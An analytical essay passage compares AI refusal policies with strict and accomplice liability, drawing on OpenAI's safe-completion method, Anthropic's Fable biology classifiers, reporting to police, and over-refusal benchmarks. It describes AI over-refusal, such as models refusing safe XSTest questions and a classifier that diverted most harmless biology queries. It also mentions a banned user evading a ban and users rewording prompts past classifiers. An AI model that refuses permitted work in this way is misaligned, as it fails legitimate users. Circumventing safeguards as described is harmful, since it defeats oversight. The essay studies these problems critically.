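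Some refusals went further and speculated about the user. When asked for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues classed this as an expression of concern but pointed out that such concern can be as judgemental as open criticism.

These figures show that refusals often criticise, but not that they often criticise innocent people. Many of the prompts were blatant, and a person who asks where to find child abuse images deserves to hear that it is wrong. Li and colleagues did not measure false refusals or test how users reacted. To study the locksmith's position, researchers would need to test dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and count how many honest people received a lecture.

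Still, a developer could remove most of the condemnation without answering any more questions, by having the system say that it does not give this information to anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company said the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A history teacher who runs into that limit may be annoyed but has no reason to feel accused. If ChatGPT instead refused only people with suspicious-seeming reasons, the teacher would learn from a refusal that it had judged her to be one of those people. On this point, a policy that ignores intent compares well with one that tries to judge it.

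### What is left of the other objections

Hart objected that under strict liability, people who keep to the rules cannot rely on being left alone. An honest requester can't rely on getting an answer either, because they did nothing wrong to cause the refusal and so don't know what to do differently. But most refusals are a brief inconvenience, far less serious than a conviction, which can upset a person's life. The objection is stronger for people who build their work around one system, such as a security tester who loses its help halfway through a job.

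Packer's argument that threats are wasted on careful people does not apply to refusals, because a refusal doesn't work by threatening anyone. If the burglar needed the answer, refusing to give it can prevent the burglary whether or not threats would have influenced him. Hart's point about fake excuses is stronger here than in court, since a defendant who lies risks cross-examination and a charge of perjury, while a user who lies to a chatbot risks neither. Hart's further worry, that it is unfair to sacrifice careful people in order to control careless ones, still applies, but careful people lose less from a refusal than from a punishment.

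The objection about lawful activity applies most strongly to refusals. The requester is more like the lodgers whom cautious landlords would have turned away than like Sweet. The court in her case had to imagine those lodgers being refused as a side effect of holding landlords liable, but here refusal is the response itself. The developer is in the landlady's position. If people blame it loudly for the harm its users do and hardly notice the help it withholds, it will tend to refuse too much, even if each refusal is polite and does little harm.

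Strict liability also makes a conviction mean less, and something similar could happen to refusals. If a system gives the father and the burglar the same stern reply, users may come to treat refusals as a malfunction and reword their questions until they get an answer. Refusals would then no longer warn the people who need warning, which would be a practical nuisance for developers but much less serious than a loss of public confidence in the criminal courts.

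So the third premise is partly true. Like strict liability, refusals hinder lawful activity and sometimes express condemnation. But they don't punish anyone, and the case against strict liability rests mostly on punishment.

### From a partial answer to the police

Refusal is only one of the ways a developer can respond. The mildest is a partial answer, which leaves out the operational detail. A refusal withholds the whole answer. Moving the conversation to a weaker model may still produce an answer, but it can make every later answer worse, and the person may not know about the switch. Suspension cuts off access to the entire service, perhaps including the person's saved work. A report to the police can lead to an arrest.

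OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these responses, with more review for the severe ones. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and look for patterns over time. They may ban the user, who can appeal. Potentially serious cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Constantin reports that OpenAI added two intermediate steps in October 2026 for users who fixate on violence. ChatGPT can end the chat automatically, and the company may pause an account after several such endings.

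The differences from punishment that protect a refusal from the criticism of strict liability disappear as responses become more severe. A suspension takes away something the person already had, responds to what they have done, and singles them out. A police report can lead to the loss of their liberty. The case for asking more about culpability as severity rises is therefore the same as Sayre's case for allowing small fines, but not long prison terms, without proof of fault. Asking more is also practical, because severe responses are rare and do not have to happen within seconds.

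Another reason to review flagged users is that nearly all of them are likely to be innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will try to kill someone this year, and its classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people. If reviewers clear 99% of those, about 100 will remain, which police could manage, but the reviewers will probably also clear some of the nine.

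### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked at the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, after an automated system flagged it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that employees debated a referral and that the company's leadership decided the conversations did not meet its threshold.

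On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot and killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She said it had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method or a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

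The public cannot yet judge whether the reviewers should have seen more. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to give it the shooter's chats. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

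On the facts known so far, the case is an argument against setting too high a standard for when a company should act. Strict liability is wrong because it requires too little inquiry into the person. Here people did examine the account, but they didn't tell the police because it fell short of their standard. A company is also poorly equipped to determine guilt. It can read messages, but it can't visit the home, talk to the family or find out whether there are guns in the house. The police can do these things if the company reports the account.

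The law professor Anat Lior finds a model for this in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. No one warned her, and he later killed her. In 1976 California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrow version of this duty for AI companies, which would apply only after a system had flagged a user and humans had reviewed the case.

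In her other article, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) notes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, that violent talk online is common and rarely names a victim, and that there would be many false alarms. A broad duty to report could also encourage companies to monitor their users more closely, or to stop monitoring them so that they have nothing to report. She expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness. The privacy problem is harder to avoid, because a more careful inquiry requires strangers to read more of someone's private conversations.

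A mistaken report can seriously harm the person reported. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that could matter a great deal in judging whether he was planning, fantasising or answering a leading question. Rijo also notes that OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals led to charges, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often its referrals are mistaken.

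Both cases support careful review before a report, but careful review does not require a high threshold for reporting. Reviewers can read the whole conversation, including the system's replies, and still report a risk they consider far from certain. Police routinely open investigations on suspicion, while a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

Reviewers should look for danger more than culpability. A man in psychosis who intends to kill his neighbour may bear no blame, but the police or a doctor should still hear about him because his intention makes him dangerous. His illness is a reason to send different help. Culpability would be more relevant to a permanent ban imposed as a penalty, since a person who made threats while ill and has recovered has a fair claim to get the account back.

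## What current refusal policies respond to

The argument that likens refusals to strict liability depends on the factual claim that some policies require refusal regardless of why a person is asking. Developers publish enough to check this claim, though written rules only partly predict how a model will respond. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's written rules are usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and that training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with them.

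### Four ways to withhold an answer

Trained refusal is the oldest of the common methods. A developer trains a model on many harmful requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for refusing similar requests and answering the rest. The model learns from these examples which requests to refuse, but nobody can inspect it to see exactly where it draws the line.

Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains a model to leave out the dangerous part of an answer and give the rest. A classifier is a smaller system that runs beside the main model and flags requests or answers for blocking. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, which is convenient for rules that are likely to change.

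Removing dangerous material from training data limits what a model knows before anyone makes a request. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew little about the subject, and they resisted learning it when trained on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering applies to every requester alike, so the model lacks the same knowledge whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist is asking, and explaining the purpose of the request doesn't change that.

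### From the wording of a request to the content of an answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains OpenAI's change of method with two requests about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details. An older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, o3, fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material.

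OpenAI's plain-language summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, attributes this to too much reliance on intent. o3 was indeed judging intent, but its only evidence was the phrasing of the request. A policy meant to weigh the requester's purpose can therefore end up depending on surface wording if the system has to guess that purpose from a sentence or two.

Safe completion mostly replaces guessing the user's intent with judging what the answer would enable. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour told models to refuse any request that sought instructions for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The revised policy prohibits "meaningful facilitation", meaning a response that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for carrying out the act can all do this. If someone asks for car thieves'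 most effective strategies, for example, the model may describe commonly known methods in broad terms but may not give operational detail.

In the first of two training stages, developers attach the written safety policy to a request and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. They record its reasoning and its answer, discard the unsafe examples, and train the new model on the rest with the policy text removed from the request. The new model thus learns to recall the rules without seeing them. It should answer harmless questions directly, give high-level guidance where the policy restricts the content, and refuse where even partial help would be unsafe, with a brief reason and some alternatives.

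In the second stage, the model produces answers and two scoring models rate each one from 0 to 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the requester asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the person's underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting something useful instead. The reward is the product of the two scores:

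*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal keyless cars, and the model generates three answers. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Candidate answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the equipment and gives every step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Outlines the common methods and how owners can protect their cars | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Says only that it can't help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

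Training then makes answers like the outline more likely. Under refusal training, if the developer had labelled the request harmful, the bare refusal would have counted as correct and the outline as a mistake.

Multiplying by *s* makes safety an absolute limit only when *s* is 0. If the scoring model classed the full instructions as a borderline violation and gave them 0.7 for safety, their reward would be 0.63, which is higher than the outline's. How much a model reveals therefore depends on how heavily the scoring model penalizes violations, as well as on the written policy.

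### What the evaluation measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from real ChatGPT use. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private data. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but these models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so they also compared two models that differed only in that training. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an automated grader rated the answers.

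GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the matched pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain came from replacing bare refusals with warnings, permitted information and safer alternatives.

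Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are better evidence about safety than about what honest requesters gain or lose. The helpfulness averages included only answers the grader had labelled safe. If o3 gave a licensed fireworks engineer a complete calculation and the grader labelled it unsafe, its usefulness to the engineer would not count toward the average. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and referred the requester to industry standards and the manufacturer's data. A grader could fairly label that answer safe and somewhat helpful, but the engineer would still have to find the figures elsewhere.

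A separate comparison by human reviewers partly fills this gap. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, with the rest tied. But the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves, and the figures combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so they don't show how often an honest professional would have preferred o3's answer.

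### What a stated intention changes

The scoring models evaluate the answer together with the request, so what a requester says about their purpose can change the reward. When a requester declares illicit intent, OpenAI's policy prohibits even high-level information that it otherwise permits. If the person asking about keyless cars adds that he wants to steal his neighbour's, the outline breaks the policy. Its safety score should fall towards zero, and a refusal receives the higher reward.

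OpenAI gives a starker example in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the formula and the answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, with a note about safety. A user who asks for help building such a bomb, and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, should get neither the formula nor the answer. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant declines to help with the bomb but then gives the volume of an ordinary sphere. Withholding a formula taught in school prevents very little, so the rule here mainly serves to avoid endorsing the plan.

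This rule is not surface-based, since whether the model may provide a given calculation depends on why the person wants it. A bad purpose can narrow what the model may provide, but Yuan and colleagues describe no rule under which a stated good intention widens it. For restricted content such as weapons instructions, the *Model Spec* allows no "good cause" exception, even for seemingly legitimate research.

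OpenAI explains its reasoning most explicitly in an example about politics. A man says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may offer general arguments for the other side but may not tailor its persuasion to him, even though he is the one asking to be persuaded. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Hart made much the same point about criminals who hope to fake an excuse.

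Context widens the limits for some sensitive material. The assistant may produce gore or explicit sexual content where a scientific, historical or artistic setting makes it appropriate, and it may quote extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful. The exception for propaganda depends more on the form of the answer than on who the user is. The assistant has to label the quotation and present it critically, but the user does not have to prove that she is a teacher. Models may also translate or summarise restricted text that a user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from a translation.

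Honest requesters usually fare better than the lack of a good-cause exception suggests. If a person's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In an example from OpenAI, someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without first having to defend the industry's ethics. An innocent explanation may still help if a request would otherwise look sinister, but it only restores the normal limit.

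These rules may have changed slightly since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and factual accuracy. The notes mention no change to how the spec treats intent, but the August revision included a few small changes that OpenAI did not describe.

It is reasonable to give stated bad intentions more weight than stated good ones. A burglar gains by claiming to be a locksmith, but a locksmith gains nothing from the reverse lie, so a confession is usually better evidence than an excuse. The policy will still lead to mistakes about people who are joking, writing fiction or venting their anger.

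A user's circumstances can be a reason to limit help even when they don't imply culpability. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent, then asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should respond with concern and suggest a crisis line, but not name a shop.

### Biology questions and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Early data suggested that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one of these "fallbacks", as Anthropic calls them. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

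One reason was the model's skill in biology. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy. Mythos 5 did better than sophisticated protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Someone could use that ability to design either a treatment or a dangerous virus.

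Another reason was that dangerous work and ordinary research can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic also worried about well-resourced attackers, including states with weapons programmes, who know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research.

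The company chose a broad rule that it knew would frustrate legitimate users, because it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate safeguarded subjects from permitted ones, and described the harmless uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help more people understand their symptoms and laboratory results, study biology and do clinical work.

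That figure also indicates how broad the original rule was. If the new classifier catches nearly all the dangerous requests that the old one caught, then Anthropic had no lasting reason to divert about 85 of every 100 biology requests that it diverted at launch. Anthropic had expected the original rule to be too cautious, and it turned out to be far too cautious, at least by the standard the company adopted two months later.

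The update did little for professional researchers. Anthropic still sent requests it considered dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. When an honest virologist's question falls under this rule, Anthropic does not count it as a false positive, because the classifier is meant to catch such questions. It may still be a false refusal in the sense used here, if she should have had the full answer. A more accurate classifier cannot help her unless Anthropic changes which questions it is meant to catch.

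Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are similar. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries fall back to Opus 5, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Vetted organisations can apply through verification programmes for a more permissive model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses, although it had reduced false positives since the launch of Fable 5.

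Fable's classifiers check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services as well as the latest message, so a scientist can trigger a fallback to another model with a document she did not write. Anthropic describes this extra material only as a possible cause of a block, and does not suggest that a laboratory's safety protocol in the same folder would get her a fuller answer. If she switches back to Fable, the original request may trigger the classifier again, though Anthropic notes that editing the message often helps.

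The billing rule is the part of the system closest to strict liability. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable produces any output, Anthropic still charges for it, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free. Anthropic defends the difference by saying that false positives are rarer in the categories it charges for. The charge is a price and carries no stigma, but it is partly meant to deter attackers, and innocent people who trigger the classifier also pay it.

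A flat rule is easy to defend for virology, where a few liars could cause a disaster, especially since honest users still get an answer from a capable model. The launch rule was harder to defend when it affected someone who wanted to understand a blood test. The main justification then was that Anthropic had not yet learned to tell the two kinds of question apart and did not want to wait until it could.

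### Testing whether models notice context

Researchers have measured mistaken refusals since at least 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues released *XSTest*. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that seem harmful. The tested models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a correlation close to 0.9.

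The models in those tests are now old, and the tests examine only one kind of surface error. A system that understands what "kill" means in computing can pass without taking into account who is asking. In *CASE-Bench* (2025), Guangzhi Sun, Xiao Zhan and colleagues tried to test whether models respond to the situation itself. They took contentious questions from 45 categories and paired each with one setting in which an answer would be safe and another in which it would not, for a total of 900 question-setting pairs. The settings specified details such as who was asking, who would receive the answer and under what conditions.

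More than 2,000 people then judged whether the system should answer. The setting significantly affected their judgements (*p* < 0.0001). Models often disagreed with them, and commercial models in particular tended to refuse in settings that people considered safe. This is good evidence that those models gave too little weight to favourable context. However, the test presented each setting as fact, while an ordinary user can make one up, so the result does not establish that models should believe every requester.

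The newest results concern how such insensitivity arises. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into two parts: a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained four small open-weight models on versions of the set that differed only in the form of the refusals. Each version contained 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples.

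A Llama model trained on both the stock phrase and the explanation answered 39% of the safe *XSTest* questions. When it was trained on the explanation alone, it answered 71%. The same change raised a Mistral model's rate from 49% to 75%. For example, the Llama model trained with the stock phrase refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on explanations alone gave instructions.

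Explanations worked better still when they named the specific wrong, such as counterfeiting money, instead of saying only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. With these specific explanations in its training text, the Llama model answered 80% of the safe questions. Kim and Kim suggest that a phrase repeated after every harmful request teaches a model to associate refusal with alarming words, while a specific explanation draws attention to the act that makes the request harmful.

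Removing the stock phrase also made the models slightly more likely to answer malicious requests. On one set of these requests, the share answered rose from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from zero to 6% for the Mistral model. The researchers trained these small models themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about Fable or GPT-6. But the experiment shows that a developer can produce a surface-based policy by accident, without writing a rule that bans a word. Like *XSTest*, it leaves out the harder cases in which the requester has a reason to break a rule, which *Blind Refusal* studies.

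### How far each policy is surface-based

Removing dangerous training data is completely surface-based, because it depends only on the subject. The Fable biology classifier is almost entirely surface-based too. The August update made it more accurate, but its decisions do not depend any more on who is asking. A hospital doctor now gets help because her question is clinical, and someone pretending to be a doctor can get the same help by asking the same question. Only the separate verification programmes take into account who a person is.

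Trained refusal varies with the quality of the training. A poorly trained model reacts to particular words, while a well-trained one can distinguish blowing up a balloon from blowing up a building and may pick up real evidence of purpose from a long conversation. Even o3, which was far more capable than the models in Kim and Kim's experiment, gave opposite answers to the same question when it was phrased in two ways.

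Safe completion should be less sensitive to phrasing, because the same details are dangerous however someone asks for them. It is still surface-based with respect to subject in the ordinary case, where requesters don't state their purpose and all face the same limit on detail. It stops being surface-based when someone declares a harmful purpose. Declaring a good purpose usually doesn't change the limit, so a locksmith who truthfully explains their work can expect the same answer as a burglar who says nothing about their plans.

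OpenAI defends fixed rules partly by arguing that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. It also argues that specific rules make the treatment of similar requests more consistent. Both arguments resemble Schauer's, and both are weaker once a requester has explained why they are asking.

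## Intent, knowledge and helping someone else's crime

A prescription for opioids can look the same whether the doctor is treating a patient or dealing drugs. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the cases of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, whom juries had convicted of drug offences over prescriptions they had issued. Federal law makes it a crime to dispense a controlled substance knowingly or intentionally, "except as authorized". A regulation authorises a prescription only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. Both men were licensed to prescribe, and they argued that their prescriptions met this standard and that, if some did not, they had not knowingly departed from it.

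Ruan asked the trial judge to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew his prescriptions went beyond his authority. The judge instead told jurors to measure him against generally accepted medical practice. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years and Kahn to 25. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings that had upheld the convictions. It held that once a doctor produces some evidence that he had authority, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew or intended that he was acting without it.

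Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six of the nine justices, reasoned that patients need drugs, so prescribing them is wrong only when the doctor lacks authority to do it, and the guilty mind has to extend to that lack of authority. He added that the regulation is vague and that lawful and unlawful prescriptions are often hard to tell apart. If honest mistakes could lead to prison, doctors might withhold lawful treatment that was close to the line. The government proposed, as a compromise, that a jury could convict a doctor who had not made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within the bounds of medicine. Breyer rejected this because guilt would then depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. He answered the worry that bad doctors would plead eccentric beliefs by saying that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept that anyone held it.

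A tricked locksmith believes he has the owner's permission to open a lock, while a burglar knows he does not. Authority plays the same role in writing a prescription. Unlike the burglar, Ruan supplied something for other people to use. Some of them may have lied to him about their pain, and his guilt depended on what he knew when he supplied the pills. An AI system that answers a question about a lock is in a roughly similar position.

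### The position of a helper

An AI system may be more like a shopkeeper deciding whether to sell a crowbar than a court trying the requester, which is the role the comparison with strict liability gives it. The shopkeeper decides before anything has happened, based on a few sentences and the customer's appearance, whereas a judge decides whether to condemn someone after the event and after hearing both sides. The shopkeeper can also turn away a customer who makes him uneasy without finding that customer guilty of anything. Anthropic draws a similar comparison when it likens its model to someone who teaches a lockpicking class.

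If that is right, applying a refusal policy requires establishing less than a criminal trial does. A court must determine what the defendant intended, but a helper only has to consider how he has reason to believe someone will use his help. He is not to blame if he believes a lie he had no reason to doubt. A burglar who says he has lost his key may get an answer from a chatbot or a crowbar from a hardware shop, but the success of his lie doesn't show that either did wrong.

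The ironmonger can seldom be sure that a customer is a burglar, whereas a developer whose system serves millions can be practically certain that some of its users are. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs or purposes of the kind that a jury looks for, so in a refusal rule, "what the helper believes" has to mean what the conversation gives good reason to think.

### Purpose or knowledge

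Accomplice liability is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's crime, and American lawyers have long disagreed about the state of mind it requires. Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a helper is an accomplice only if he aids the offence with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. An ironmonger who sells a crowbar to a man he knows is planning a burglary, but who doesn't care whether the burglary happens, is not an accomplice under the Code. An early draft would have made him one if he knew what the crowbar was for and it substantially helped the burglary, but the American Law Institute dropped that version.

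Two federal judges had already set out the opposing views. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man had sold counterfeit notes that were later resold to someone he had never dealt with, and prosecutors charged him as an accomplice to that person's possession of them. Judge Learned Hand reversed the conviction because, in his view, a helper must want the crime to happen and try to make it succeed through his own actions. Judge John Parker took a stricter view in *Backun v. United States* (1940). He thought that someone who sells a gun to a man he knows will use it for murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged only the normal price.

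Parker's example is persuasive. The seller's indifference does not make the murder less harmful, he could have prevented it by refusing the sale, and not caring about a murder is itself a serious moral failing. In England, Patrick Devlin similarly said in *National Coal Board v. Gamble* (1959) that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he cares only about the money. Hand's test seems better when the crime is small and the service ordinary. If knowledge were always enough, a landlord who learned that a tenant gambled illegally, or a grocer who sold food to a known burglar, would have to stop dealing with them or risk prosecution.

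A California court tried to accommodate both views in *People v. Lauria* (1967), a case that *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) applies to chatbots. Lauria ran a telephone answering service that sex workers used to take calls from clients, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. He admitted that he knew about some of them and tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court held that this was not enough to show that he intended to further the crime. It found none of the facts from which it would have inferred that intent: a stake in the crime (for instance, charging those customers more), a service with no legitimate use, or an outsized share of business from illegal use.

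The court also suggested that the seriousness of the crime matters. An operator who kept connecting kidnappers' calls, knowing they were using his lines to collect a ransom, might be guilty on knowledge alone. That qualification covers Parker's example fairly well, but it leaves the rule unclear for many crimes of intermediate seriousness.

Courts must also decide how much a helper has to know. In the English case *R v. Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought oxygen-cutting equipment that thieves used some weeks later to break into a bank. He said he had suspected that they wanted it for something illegal, perhaps for breaking up stolen goods. The appeal court held that he could be convicted only if he knew they intended the type of crime they committed. A general suspicion of illegality was not enough, but he did not need to know which bank they would target or when.

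### When a company is the helper

The U.S. Supreme Court has applied these ideas to companies with very many customers. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money and their algorithms had recommended its posts. All nine justices agreed that knowing in general terms that the group was using their platforms was not enough to make the companies liable, since they had treated it like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, says the main lesson is that a helper must take part in the wrongdoing consciously and culpably.

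In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just because he knows that some of his customers will misuse his goods. The court found that Mexico had described companies that were indifferent to trafficking and could have done more to stop it, but had not plausibly alleged that they wanted to help it succeed.

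Both were civil cases, but the justices drew their test from criminal law, and it can be applied to anyone who serves a large number of people. A developer does not become an accomplice just because it is statistically certain that some of the people asking about locks are burglars. The same is true of a hardware shop with a thousand customers, which otherwise could not sell kitchen knives.

Two American prosecutions help show what counts as criminal intent. The managers of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two managers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried parcels for online pharmacies that prosecutors said were illegal, even after repeated warnings from officials, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers.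 The government dropped that case four days into the trial. Just Security compares the two cases and finds three signs of criminal intent: how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them.

An AI company resembles FedEx on the second and third of these signs. Most of its customers are honest, and it would probably be glad to lose the others. The first sign is less favourable to the company. Twitter's algorithm passed along posts that other people had written, and FedEx carried sealed boxes, but a chatbot composes its answer to fit the request. If a man describes his neighbour's lock, his own tools and the hours when the house is empty, the reply may be as specific to his burglary as any help Backpage gave an advertiser, though usually nobody at the company knows about it.

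### Lower thresholds in New York and England

Some legislatures have made it a lesser crime to help someone commit a crime without sharing his purpose. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation in the fourth degree, a misdemeanour, if he believes he is probably aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means or opportunity for it, and in fact helps that person commit a felony. He need not want the crime to happen or be certain that it will. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a customer he thinks is probably a burglar would be guilty if the customer used it to burgle a house.

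The offence becomes more serious if the crime is one of the gravest felonies, such as murder. If an adult helps someone under sixteen, the offence also covers crimes that are not felonies. The child's lack of criminal responsibility is no defence for the adult.

England and Wales went further in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under section 45, a person can be guilty if he does something capable of assisting an offence and believes both that the offence will be committed and that his act will assist it. The offence need not take place. If the buyer of the crowbar changes his mind and goes home, the seller has still committed a crime if he held both beliefs, although he would not be guilty of facilitation in New York.

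This offence is broad enough to catch some people who have behaved sensibly, so section 50 gives a defence of acting reasonably. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, gave the example of a motorist who moves over to let a speeding car pass. She knows she is helping the other driver to break the law, but prosecuting her would be absurd. The defendant has to prove that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances as he knew or reasonably believed them to be. The court considers, among other things, how serious the expected offence was, what purpose the defendant claims to have had, and any authority he claims to have been acting under.

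### Choosing not to know

If guilt depends on knowledge, a helper can try to stay innocent by not finding out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact much like one who knows it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had accepted money to drive a car into the United States from Mexico. He knew the boot had a hidden compartment but did not look inside it. The compartment contained 110 pounds of marijuana, and the appeal court upheld his conviction.

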